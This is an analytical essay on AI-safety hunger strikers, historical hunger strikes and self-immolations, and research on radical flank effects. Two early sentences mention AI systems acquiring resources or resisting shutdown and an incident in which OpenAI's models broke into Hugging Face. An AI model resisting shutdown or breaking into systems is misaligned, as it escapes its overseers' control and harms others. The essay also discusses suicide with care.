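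The warning label was the most realistic of the demands. It would explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. It would also state how long researchers have been discussing human extinction and direct users to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had already warned its investors, so Callender was more or less asking it to also warn its customers, who numbered about 250 million according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

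Even so, the company had good reasons to refuse. No business wants to put that heading on its products, and giving in would encourage the next hunger striker. Callender had also said openly that he would take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed. Even this demand was hard to explain. Davis described instrumental convergence as the idea that AI can achieve its goals in unanticipated ways, which leaves out the frightening part, that an AI might acquire resources and resist shutdown to achieve them.

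On the eighth day of the fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted it, and nothing suggests that Callender prompted it either. A six-week delay did not meet any of the eight conditions.

### Forty days of bad press

According to Ferreira, Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days "to pressure them". That would be at least ten days longer than Reichstadter lasted. The remark makes explicit that the fast is both testimony to how seriously he takes the danger and a way to pressure the company by making refusal harm its reputation.

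Anthropic's response doesn't change how a fast works as testimony. If fasting shows that Callender is sincere, it does so by the tenth day, even if nobody at the company is watching, and the fortieth day adds little. A fast meant as pressure depends on the later days, because the company's embarrassment should grow as he gets weaker. A striker who only wanted to bear witness could therefore stop quite early, while one who wants to apply pressure has a reason to continue after he has proved his sincerity. An observer who sees him fast for longer than that proof requires needs another explanation, and zealotry and strategy both fit.

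By talking about bad press, Callender drew attention to his strategy. This should help his reputation for judgement, since it shows he has some idea of how the fast is supposed to work, which Samin had complained that Reichstadter lacked. But it also makes Callender's suffering start to look like a bargaining tool, and some people will think it wrong to hold a company responsible for harm he is choosing to do to himself. In the experiments on extreme protest, the loss of support began with a judgement of immorality.

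The pressure probably would not work. Anthropic made no public response in the first weeks of Reichstadter's fast, and it did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment about Callender's. It had also just completed a record stock market flotation, so a few unfriendly headlines were unlikely to frighten it. Callender's health limits make him look sane, but they also weaken the threat. If he will stop when his health reaches a certain point, the company can wait for that point, as DeepMind could wait for Sheremet's three weeks to pass.

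Reporters understood the remark very differently. TechSpot took it to mean that he could go without food for 40 days or more. Ferreira's headline said that the hunger striker "threatens" to go that long and to "target" OpenAI next. Those are ordinary words for a campaign, but people had also used them about the attack in April, and here they described a man who was sitting still and not eating. InternetUA, relying on another outlet, reported that he didn't want to go beyond 40 days because he wished to spare the company bad publicity, which was almost the reverse of what he had said.

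Moses and Jesus both fasted for 40 days in the Bible, and a newspaper had already called the strikers of 2025 "doom prophets". Callender seems to have chosen 40 days for its effect on Anthropic's reputation, but he can't prevent people from connecting it with the biblical fasts.

Early coverage mostly treated Callender gently. TechSpot called worries about recursive self-improvement understandable. Davis recalled the previous year's hunger strikes but did not mention Kirchner or the attack on Altman, which suggests that a reporter can write about a committed opponent of AI without bringing up past violence. But both outlets cover technology for readers who already know what the companies have been saying, and nobody appears to have asked the wider public for its opinion of him. According to InternetUA, Callender said that several Anthropic employees had been sympathetic, as had some people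 he believed to be connected with the investment firm a16z. Trazzi heard similar things in London. We don't know whether anyone's opinion of the danger changed in either case.

### The disagreement over drastic measures

In a report on Callender for Mission Local, Pho asked whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures, and described a gap between how urgent its advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic action. People like Callender and those who blocked Anthropic's doors are willing to take such action, but most of the movement is not, including Pause AI US, which expelled Stop AI's founders for wanting to break the law.

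Outsiders can criticize the movement for the gap between its warnings and its members' behavior. The EA Forum essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* asks why, if AI is so dangerous, people aren't taking to the streets in their millions. Someone who says everyone may die within ten years and then carries on with normal life seems not to believe it. Reichstadter and Sheremet both thought a person who sees an emergency should act as though there is one, and most of the movement doesn't meet that standard.

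The inference is weaker than it looks, because people who fear AI may still hold back. They may think drastic measures don't work, have children to look after, or hope somebody else will go first. Samin shared the strikers' fear but opposed the 2025 strikes because he didn't think they would help. Restraint of that kind shows judgement, but it is much less visible than a hunger strike.

The attack on Altman's home gives outsiders another reason to be glad of the gap between the stakes people believe in and what they are willing to do. If willingness to act rose in step with the stakes, anyone who believed in human extinction would be willing to do almost anything, including what Moreno-Gama is accused of. People who expect a catastrophe are safe to live beside because most of them have limits that don't depend on its size. The same EA Forum essay calls for a movement that makes a pause politically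 plausible, and says that it must come with "not peace, but a sword". It adds "metaphorically" in brackets, a clarification that readers might have found unnecessary before April 2026.

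## How observers judged earlier hunger strikes and self-immolations

Nobody appears to have surveyed the public about the AI hunger strikers. Older protests left better evidence of public opinion, because people voted on them, answered polls about them and argued over them for decades. Millions of people came to see some of those protesters as martyrs. Others were remembered as fanatics or as people who needed medical help, and views of the same person could differ in this way from one city to another.

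### What a century of hunger strikes achieved

In *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008) studied hunger strikes around the world between 1906 and 2004, using reports from *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They concluded that the strikes were typically small, short and fairly successful against governments. According to Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013), nearly 70 per cent took place in prisons, and the vast majority targeted governments. About 6 per cent of the strikers died. Roughly three-quarters of the protests ended voluntarily, and nearly 76 per cent of strikers got at least some of what they wanted.

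Even if success means winning only "at least some" demands, people can disagree about whether a strike succeeded. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013), the strike ended without any concessions from Britain. But Melaugh notes in *The Hunger Strike of 1981* that three days after it ended, a minister announced changes that went a long way towards meeting many of the prisoners' demands. A researcher could therefore count the strike as a failure or a success. For someone giving a warning, concessions are the wrong measure, because a government can make them to avoid a death in custody without believing the striker.

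The data also come from newspapers, which don't report every hunger strike. Suppose 1,000 people go on hunger strike and 200 get some of what they demand. If newspapers report 60 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures, they will cover 120 successes and 40 failures, and the success rate will look like 75 per cent instead of 20. Nobody knows how large the real bias is. Newspapers are probably more likely to report a strike that ends in death, since a death is news almost anywhere, so the true death rate may well be below 6 per cent.

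Researchers have added to the problem by choosing famous cases. *Food refusal as a protest tool* (2020), a study of Belgian prisons between the world wars, points out that historians have written much about the suffragettes and the Irish republicans but have mostly neglected individuals with no political movement behind them. A lone man protesting outside an AI company has more in common with those individuals.

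*Achieving justice by starvation*, a thesis that also relied on media reports, found that hunger strikers were slightly more likely to win concessions in non-democracies. This is odd if hunger strikes work by winning over the public, since public opinion matters more to elected governments. Concessions may have little to do with persuasion, or newspapers may just report fewer failed strikes in non-democracies.

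The Atlantic article that quoted Scanlan's figures argued that a hunger strike works only if people already sympathise with the cause. Both Americans and Iraqis mocked Saddam Hussein when he refused food for 19 days in captivity in 2006. People also mocked Cindy Sheehan, an American whose son had died in the Iraq War, when she fasted against the war that year, especially after she blogged about drinking a coffee with ice cream in it. They would not have cared what she drank if she had been marching instead. Fasting to prove commitment invites scrutiny, and a small lapse can lose a protester more credibility than the fast gained.

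### Prison strikes in 1981 and 2025

Bobby Sands, who led the Irish Republican Army (IRA) prisoners in Northern Ireland's Maze Prison, stopped eating on 1 March 1981. The IRA was fighting to end British rule, and its prisoners wanted the government to treat them as political prisoners again by letting them wear their own clothes and excusing them from prison work. Nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want a united Ireland, had grown less supportive of the IRA in the late 1970s as its violence continued, according to an account in The Journal.

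Sands won a parliamentary by-election from prison on 9 April and died on 5 May. The constituency chose his successor on 20 August. CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, has both results.

| | April 1981 | August 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' candidate (Sands, then Owen Carron) | 30,492 | 31,278 |
| Ulster Unionist candidate | 29,046 | 29,048 |
| Other candidates | None stood | 3,401 |
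| Turnout | 86.9% | 88.6% |

Between the two elections, Sands and most of the nine other men died, and the unionist vote rose by two votes. Totals can hide voters who switched in opposite directions, and some who voted for Sands may have hoped to save his life rather than to endorse him. Still, there is no sign that unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want to remain in the United Kingdom, became more sympathetic to the prisoners.

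The strike dramatically raised the prisoners' standing in Catholic areas, according to a history that Melaugh quotes, because people now saw them accepting suffering for their cause as well as inflicting it. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, won 13.4 per cent of the vote in Northern Ireland in June 1983. The strike seems to have helped the prisoners most among people who already wanted a united Ireland but disliked the IRA's killing.

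Not all nationalists took the prisoners' side. As a hunger strike approached, the Irish Commission for Justice and Peace criticised the authorities as inflexible, but also urged the prisoners to de-escalate and noted that a European human rights body had rejected their claim to political status. Ross (2011) thinks many moderate nationalists shared this view.

According to UnHerd, unionists knew the IRA as an aggressor and feared that the rest of the world would now see it as a victim. Two weeks after Sands died, the hardline Democratic Unionist Party won 26.57 per cent of first preferences in local elections, more than double its share in 1977. This may not have been a backlash against the hunger strike. Cheney's *Inside Northern Ireland's 1981 archives* quotes officials who thought the rival Ulster Unionist Party had been losing support steadily, perhaps because its leader lacked flair.

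McKenna, Lynn and Melaugh's *Polls of Opinion and Attitude in Northern Ireland, 1973-2004* lists no survey that asked Catholics and Protestants separately about the strike, so the elections are the best evidence of how the two communities differed. It does list an August 1981 survey of 1,028 people in England, Scotland and Wales, in which 89 per cent had no sympathy at all for the hunger strikers. In the same survey, 54 per cent wanted British troops out of Northern Ireland immediately or within five years, and only 24 per cent wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Many Britons were apparently willing to give the IRA a good part of what it was fighting for but had no sympathy for the hunger strikers. They were probably tired of the conflict and angry about the bombs.

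The largest hunger strike in British prisons since then began on 2 November 2025. The eight people who took part were awaiting trial over actions they had allegedly carried out for Palestine Action at an arms company's research site or a Royal Air Force base. The government had banned Palestine Action, a direct-action network, as a terrorist organisation. The strikers objected to the ban, their prison conditions and their detention before trial. One of them, Heba Muraisi, refused food for 73 days before stopping in mid-January 2026.

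Observers could see the hunger strikers as prisoners of conscience if they thought the ban on Palestine Action was absurd, or as terrorists putting pressure on the courts if they accepted it. The hunger strike gave neither group much reason to change its mind about the ban, though even people who didn't support Palestine Action could recognise long detention without a conviction as a grievance. None of the prisoners stood for Parliament, so there is no vote like the one in 1981 to show whether opinion moved.

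### A monk in Saigon and a banned movement in Beijing

A hunger striker threatens to die but can stop. Biggs's *Dying for a cause—alone?* defines self-immolation as killing oneself in protest, or trying to, without harming anyone else. Biggs searched English-language newspapers and newswires and found 533 cases between 1963 and 2002, though he thinks the true number was between 800 and 3,000. Most self-immolations had little or no effect.

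By far the largest wave of self-immolations was in India in 1990, after the government proposed reserving more university places and government jobs for lower castes. At least 220 people, mostly students from privileged castes, took part within ten weeks. The number of people willing to die over the proposal doesn't settle whether it was unjust.

The Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức died by self-immolation in Saigon in June 1963, in protest against South Vietnam's Catholic-led government. An American journalist's photograph spread the news around the world. Foreign observers could see that the government was persecuting Buddhists, and an organised Buddhist movement was ready to explain his protest. His death also troubled the US government, which had been presenting South Vietnam as an outpost of freedom.

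Thích Thiên-Ân, another monk quoted in The New Republic, said that Buddhism's first precept forbids killing, including killing oneself, and defended Quảng Đức's self-immolation only as a response to an emergency. Biggs describes the practice as established but controversial. He also found that the movement's leaders understood the Western media and planned the event for maximum publicity, though the initiative was Quảng Đức's own. This planning could have made the protest look like a stunt, but most foreign observers saw only the photograph.

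In January 2001, several people set themselves on fire in Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and two died, including a child. The Chinese government identified them as followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement it had banned in 1999. Falun Gong's representatives denied that they were genuine followers and said its teachings forbid killing. What happened is still disputed. State television broadcast footage of the event as proof that the movement was a dangerous cult, and by most accounts many Chinese people who had thought the ban excessive turned against Falun Gong.

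In both Saigon and Beijing, a government was suppressing a religious movement, so a visible oppressor did not guarantee that observers would see the protesters as martyrs. Those who died could not correct what others said about them, and the two cases differed in who told the story. In Saigon, a foreign photographer recorded the event and a movement stood by the man who died. In Beijing, the government controlled the pictures, and the movement disowned the people in them.

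Observers could also judge the same death in opposite ways. Alice Herz, an 82-year-old peace activist who had fled Nazi Germany, died in Detroit in March 1965 after protesting against the American bombing of Vietnam. Americans quickly dismissed her as senile, according to The Conversation, while crowds in Hanoi prayed for her and the city renamed a street after her. When Norman Morrison, a 31-year-old Quaker, died in a similar protest that November, American newspapers put his death on their front pages and connected it with the war. By then far more Americans knew about the fighting, and Morrison was younger than Herz and protested at the Pentagon. His death did not stop the war, as his daughter later said.

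### Protest or illness

Wynn Bruce, a photographer and practising Buddhist from Colorado, died by self-immolation in 2022. He left no explanation, but his father and friends thought he had been protesting about climate change. His father also said that Bruce had made an earlier attempt, after which the family arranged psychological support. Aaron Bushnell, a 25-year-old member of the US Air Force, died the same way in 2024 in a protest about Palestine. The Conversation reports that journalists called his death and another man's that spring "extreme" and "grotesque", and that people commented on a decline in both men's mental health.

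Part of the public argument about Bruce was over whether to call his death a suicide. A friend of his, a climate scientist and Zen priest, said it was not a suicide and described it as an act of compassion. Other people thought her statement might encourage vulnerable people to copy him. A Buddhist retreat centre then said it would have stopped him if it had known, and that it hoped people could hear his message "without condoning his method".

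Two suicide-prevention specialists had gone further in 2018, after the death of David Buckel, a lawyer who also cited the climate. They wrote to *The New York Times* that people do not die by suicide because of any public policy issue. If they meant that Buckel's stated reason played no part, the claim is too strong, because nobody can know that. But they were right that a political reason rarely explains a suicide by itself, since millions of people share the same fears and don't harm themselves.

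Pierre (2024), in *Suicide, Terrorism, or Martyrdom*, cites a study of self-immolations, most of them unconnected with politics. In richer countries, they usually involved men with mental illnesses. An American who suspects illness on hearing of a case is therefore making a reasonable guess, not just avoiding the politics. Biggs studied only protest self-immolations, using written statements and survivors' accounts. He thought that a few cases suggested a psychiatric disorder but that most people's reasons made sense. Pierre warns that friends and supporters have a motive to describe the dead favourably, and that someone without a diagnosis may still not have been mentally healthy.

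Professional assessments can also reflect the observer's values. Wei and Brendel (2010), in *Psychiatry and Hunger Strikes*, write that when psychiatrists judge whether a prisoner who refuses food is competent to decide, they are limited by, among other things, poor access to information and their profession's values about death and suicide. Prison doctors have sometimes served their employers instead of their patients. Delmas (2023), in *The Right to Hunger Strike*, describes how doctors in the past often got round prisoners' right to refuse treatment by calling them mentally incompetent, or suicidal rather than engaged in protest.

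A protester loses credibility differently when observers think he is mentally ill rather than a zealot. They think a zealot has a bad reason for believing the warning, but they may not ask about a mentally ill protester's reasons, because the illness already explains his act to them. They can easily pity him and do nothing more. The Conversation argues that people should judge the politics and the protester's mental health separately, which is good advice but hard to follow when his act is the main evidence for both.

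Even death may not bring the attention campaigners expect from extreme protest. The New Republic described coverage of Bruce's death as startlingly sparse, probably because guidelines for journalists discourage speculation about motives, details of the method and anything that glamorises suicide. The guidelines exist because suicides rise after prominent coverage. The magazine's article ended with a suicide-prevention number. In the United States anyone thinking about suicide can now call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland Samaritans answer on 116 123.

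### Why the verdict follows the cause

Pierre, a psychiatrist, attributes these disagreements to what he calls cultural sanctioning. He argues that whether people regard a death as a good one depends on who they are and whether they support the cause. When Tibetans began killing themselves in protest at Chinese rule, sympathetic Tibetans called them heroes, while the Chinese government initially called the protests terrorism and blamed mental illness. Both sides had political motives, as supporters wanted the deaths to matter and the government wanted to prevent more. The Dalai Lama avoided endorsing or condemning the deaths.

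A community's judgment can also change. Pierre cites research finding that only a minority of Palestinians approved of suicide bombing during the first intifada, or uprising, but a majority did after the second. In between, people had lost hope of peace, Hamas had grown more popular and Israel's countermeasures had humiliated many Palestinians. Suicide bombers murder other people, so the comparison with peaceful protest is limited, but the shift suggests that approval depends on political conditions as well as religion or custom.

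If Pierre is right, a sacrifice is poor evidence for anyone who doesn't already accept the cause. But he reviews examples and doesn't test how people judge the same act when it is done for different causes. Some of the other evidence only partly fits his view. In 1981, most people in Britain were open to withdrawing the troops, yet nearly nine in ten had no sympathy for the hunger strikers. Some of the harshest critics of the 2025 AI hunger strikes shared the strikers' fears. Observers who agree with a cause may still object to the protester's other conduct or think the sacrifice won't work.

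Two well-known pieces of psychological research on martyrdom concern what people would do themselves, not how they judge other people's sacrifices, though their titles might suggest otherwise. Christopher Olivola and Eldar Shafir found a "martyrdom effect", in which people give more to a charity when giving involves pain or effort, as in the experiment with a picnic and a fast. Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues published a scale in 2014 that measures how ready people are to suffer or die for a cause. We couldn't tell from a high score on Bélanger's scale alone whether someone would admire a hunger striker or think he had chosen the wrong cause.

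### What AI protesters share with these cases and what they lack

Like many of these protesters, the AI hunger strikers have few allies on the spot, little power and a method that harms nobody else. They have also avoided some of the obstacles to public sympathy. The IRA prisoners belonged to an organisation that killed people, and the Palestine Action prisoners supported a banned group, whereas Michaël Trazzi, one of the AI hunger strikers, had made podcasts and had no comparable affiliation.

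A prisoner on hunger strike has a visible opponent in the state, which holds him, controls his food and is held responsible if he dies. When American suffragists went on hunger strike in 1917, the authorities force-fed them. Waging Nonviolence argues that this cruelty helped turn opinion in favour of votes for women more than imprisonment alone would have. In Biggs's terms, the government had added unequal harm to a voluntary sacrifice. AI companies, by contrast, have left hunger strikers alone, and the strikers are free to go home at any time.

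That freedom also makes it easier to accuse them of blackmail. Delmas quotes an Israeli minister who called a hunger strike by 1,200 Palestinian prisoners "extortion", and an Australian minister who called an asylum seeker's strike "emotional blackmail". She accepts that such strikes are coercive but defends them because prisoners are vulnerable to abuse and have few effective ways to complain. A free man outside an office can write, vote, march and speak to reporters, so her defence hardly applies to him. Even Gandhi thought the suffragettes' and Irish republicans' hunger strikes were close to blackmail. He distinguished them from his own fasts, which he saw as appeals to fellow Indians. He would presumably have seen Elliot Callender's talk of bad press for Anthropic as close to blackmail too.

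Scanlan's success rate is a poor guide to what a hunger striker can expect from an AI company, because most of the strikes in his data took place in prisons and targeted governments. The Atlantic article argued that hunger strikes work best when there is an obvious solution. A prison can, for example, give a prisoner back his own clothes. Only the smallest of the AI strikers' demands, such as a meeting, a conditional promise or a warning label, have a similarly obvious solution.

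Prisoners also protest about something that has already happened to them. People who doubted Sands's politics could still check what the prison allowed him to wear. The AI protesters are warning about a future harm to everyone, so their closest predecessors are Bruce and Buckel. Much of the discussion of those two men turned to their state of mind, even though climate change had already begun and scientists agreed on its cause. Herz and Morrison were received differently, which suggests that AI protesters may get a better hearing as the public learns more about the danger, but that would depend on other people's evidence rather than on greater sacrifices.

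Hunger strikers can take steps to avoid being seen as patients. *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* advises them to steer the story away from self-harm and to make clear that they never want anyone to die. Callender's published health limits do this, and so did Trazzi's decision to stop when doctors told him to. Such limits are worth having for the striker's sake, whatever observers think.

Waging Nonviolence warned in 2013 that Americans who fast on the doorstep of a chief executive who has no connection to fasting will probably end up in jail or dead, and win nothing. When the homelessness campaigner Mitch Snyder fasted in Washington, President Reagan twice met his demands. The article attributes this mainly to an established campaign that used many other tactics, but adds that Reagan's Irish descent helped. In pre-Christian Ireland, a commoner could press a claim against someone of higher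 status by fasting at his door, and people considered it disgraceful for the debtor not to pay. Neighbours understood what the fast meant and could find out whether the debtor owed the money.

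## Whether extreme protesters help or harm moderate warners

A hunger striker whom everyone dismisses as a zealot may still affect how people treat the next person who warns about AI. Sociologists call this a *radical flank effect*, in which a movement's radicals change how much support its moderates get. The effect can help or harm the moderates. A researcher who only resigned may look level-headed compared with the hunger striker, which is a *contrast* effect, or the public may see both as fanatics, which is *contamination*.

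The term comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied the funding of American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab's summary of his account, radical black organisations provoked no white backlash, and white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. Haines classed Martin Luther King's organisation as radical, though few people would do so now. It is hard to tell from this kind of history which came first, because radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics when moderates are already winning attention and support.

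### What the experiments varied

Experiments can establish the order of cause and effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on the climate with 1,656. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately and kept the second group moderate.

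In the animal rights experiment, the first group was described as wanting either kinder farming or an end to all use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat lorries in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, taught the public about the scientific consensus and lobbied governments. In this it resembled the more conventional AI safety groups.

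| Rating of the moderate group | When the other group used moderate tactics | When it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (out of 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (out of 7) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification (out of 100) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (out of 100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
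| Climate: how radical its tactics seemed (out of 100) | 19.1 | 14.9 |

Support for the moderates rose only slightly, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, roughly four times the moderates' gain.

The first group's tactics produced the benefit. Its aims had no significant effect on any rating of the moderates in the climate experiment, and did not change support for them in the other experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group has done more than what it says it wants, because groups word their aims to make themselves look good.

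Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made it easy to contrast them. Simpson and colleagues warn that with a longer gap, people might carry their dislike of the radicals over to the moderates. The experiments also had no condition in which participants read about the moderates alone. They therefore show that a radical group helps moderates more than a second moderate group does, but not whether it helps them compared with having no other group.

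The moderate groups grew more popular, but participants' support for climate policy and for eating less meat did not increase. Neither experiment measured whether people found the moderates' claims more credible.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign. From 7 to 11 November 2022, supporters of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The pollster YouGov surveyed 1,741 UK adults on the Friday before the protests, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. Social Change Lab released its own write-up first, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

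According to that write-up, the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

The effect is small even if the protests caused all of it. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points of extra support, a third of the 0.06-point rise in the survey, so something else presumably produced the rest.

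The obvious alternative explanation is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which ran from 6 to 18 November. Anyone following climate news that fortnight would have heard more about everybody involved, and the survey had no comparison group of people the protests hadn't reached. Social Change Lab replies that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, as it should have been if the summit explained the pattern. That is a reasonable point, though people can come to like an environmental charity more without changing their minds about policy.

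The measure of awareness was also poor. Around 60 per cent of respondents claimed to have heard of organisations that Social Change Lab had invented. One reader of the write-up suggested that people who like to seem well informed about the environment might say they had heard of Just Stop Oil and also speak well of Friends of the Earth. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes some of this problem, but not if the first survey made people more interested. The survey also described the two groups side by side, which would have sharpened any contrast between them.

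Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil did not make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab later wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support the charity. A before-and-after survey makes that plausible but can't establish it.

### A large null result and a divided press

The largest experiment on the question found no effect of extreme protest on support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate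 movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. If participants were divided evenly, each group had about 1,600 people, so the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit to the moderate group as large as the one in the American experiments.

Results also vary between smaller studies. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people invented news articles about a protest over sustainable catering at a British university, and gave 455 people invented articles about American opposition to fracking. In the first experiment, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, it lowered support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

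A German study tracked the effect over several years of real news. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the attitudes of 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments towards Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. They compared attitudes after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with attitudes after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

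In readers' comments, the effect depended on the newspaper's political leaning. At left-leaning outlets, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 per cent, while ten articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10 per cent. At right-leaning outlets, ten articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5 per cent, while ten about Fridays for Future raised them by 4 per cent. The blockades seem to have made Fridays for Future look better by contrast to readers of left-leaning outlets and worse by association to readers of right-leaning ones.

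The articles themselves were relatively more favourable to the moderates after coverage of the radicals, whatever the outlet's politics, but mostly because journalists' attitudes to Fridays for Future soured after heavy coverage of it and held steady after heavy coverage of Last Generation. None of the gains lasted. Over the longer term, the odds of support in left-leaning comments rose by 14 per cent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7 per cent for every 100 about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are an unusual group, so these figures describe the most engaged readers better than the public.

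Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found that Republicans and Democrats responded alike. The participants read clear descriptions of two separately named groups, but newspaper readers learn about activists from journalists and politicians, some of whom want the groups to seem like one.

British coverage of Just Stop Oil shows how that can happen. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found the word "eco-zealots" in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group between March 2023 and March 2025. The *Daily Mail* used it in nearly a third of its articles about the group, as another word for climate activists. A reader who picks up that usage has no separate word for an activist who obeys the law. The government and right-leaning newspapers also tried to link Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party.

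Moderates can also get less press coverage than radicals. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion, which had moved away from disruption, held a London march at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's biggest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more press that month. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's campaign had not turned the public against net-zero policies, which is more encouraging than the French result. They thought its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous, and that surveys around real events supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

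The studies make it plausible that extreme protesters help moderates slightly and briefly among people who already lean toward the moderates' side, but they don't justify counting on that help.

### Telling Pause AI from Stop AI

Contrast with extreme protesters can help moderates only if people know that they are separate groups. Social Change Lab thought it would work best in large movements, such as the climate movement, where the public can easily tell moderates from radicals. AI campaigning is newer and smaller, and its two best-known protest groups have similar names, Pause AI and Stop AI.

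Those names describe the groups' aims, which made little difference in the American experiments. Their tactics ought to matter more, because Pause AI publicly rejects the law-breaking that Stop AI's founders favoured. Pause AI's American leader, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more from the contrast with radicals if they openly dissociate themselves from them, and Pause AI has done about as much as a group can to do so.

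Pause AI still faced questions after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. Goldman's article carefully separated the two groups, but its headline introduced them together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". Elmore expects people to find it harder to paint everyone "with one brush" as they learn more about AI.

No published survey appears to have asked whether the public has heard of Pause AI or Stop AI, or can tell them apart. A good survey would include some invented groups, because many people claimed to know the ones Social Change Lab made up. It could then ask which group blocks doors and which lobbies Congress. If most people are guessing, Pause AI's rule against law-breaking can't be improving its public reputation much, although it may still help with politicians and reporters who have dealt with both groups.

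Sharing a label with extreme protesters can harm moderates even when the groups are distinct. An animal advocate who commented on Social Change Lab's findings thought that a minority of campaigners had poisoned the word "vegan" in the United States. The label "doomer" could do similar harm to people who warn about AI.

Nobody has tested how a radical who harms only himself affects a moderate group, so it's unclear how well this research applies to hunger strikes. Pause AI's rule doesn't clearly separate it from a hunger striker, because fasting on a pavement is usually legal. What counts as radical also depends on local custom. An activist from Singapore, where even a lone protester needs a police permit, commented that standing in the street for 15 minutes would be considered radical there.

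### A resigned researcher's answer

Suppose a researcher has just left an AI company to warn about its work, and a reporter asks him about the people on hunger strike outside his old office. The hunger strikers may affect how seriously the listener from the worked example takes his warning.

Contamination changes what she thinks of AI warners in general, before she considers this one. Suppose the hunger strikers raise the share she takes for zealots from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the share she takes for opportunists by the same amount. Contrast changes what she learns from the resignation. After seeing how far a zealot will go, she may lower her estimate of the chance that a zealot would stop at resigning from 0.8 to 0.4.

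| How the hunger strikers affect the listener | Chance that the researcher is a sober expert | Her estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.66 | 69% |
| Contamination only | 0.53 | 57% |
| Contrast only | 0.75 | 78% |
| Both | 0.67 | 70% |

With these invented numbers, the two effects almost cancel out. But contrast requires the listener to know that this man resigned and did not fast, while a headline about doomers is enough for contamination. People who are barely paying attention are therefore more likely to be affected by contamination alone.

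A hunger striker can make a moderate warner look calmer but also less committed, a harm the experiments didn't measure. A reporter may then ask why he isn't fasting too if he expects a catastrophe. The question would be most awkward for someone who, like Jacob Coxon, had given up fairly little. A good answer is the one Mikhail Samin gave in 2025, that he shares the strikers' fear but doesn't think a fast will help. This defends the warner's sincerity and gives some evidence of his judgement.

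Endorsing the fast would be risky. In the experiment with the fictional scientist Alex Fraser, people did not clearly distinguish between a scientist who endorsed a protest and one who joined it, so the researcher could take on much of the strikers' reputation without fasting. Denouncing the strikers would also be risky, because the researcher would look callous towards someone who is visibly suffering, and if he called them zealots, his critics could use the same word for him.

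Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg blog post, suggests that radical and moderate groups can both benefit from stressing the grievances they share. To do this, the researcher might say that the strikers are right to be worried, that he would not do what they are doing and that he hopes they will eat, and then describe what he saw at the company. His description of the company matters most, because the hunger strikers can supply everything else in the interview.

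Simpson and colleagues also suggest that moderates may gain popularity by calling attention to radicals whose tactics differ from their own. That advice is defensible when the radicals are blocking a road, but when they are on hunger strike, it gives the researcher a reason to want the fast to continue. The largest experiment also did not detect the gain in popularity.
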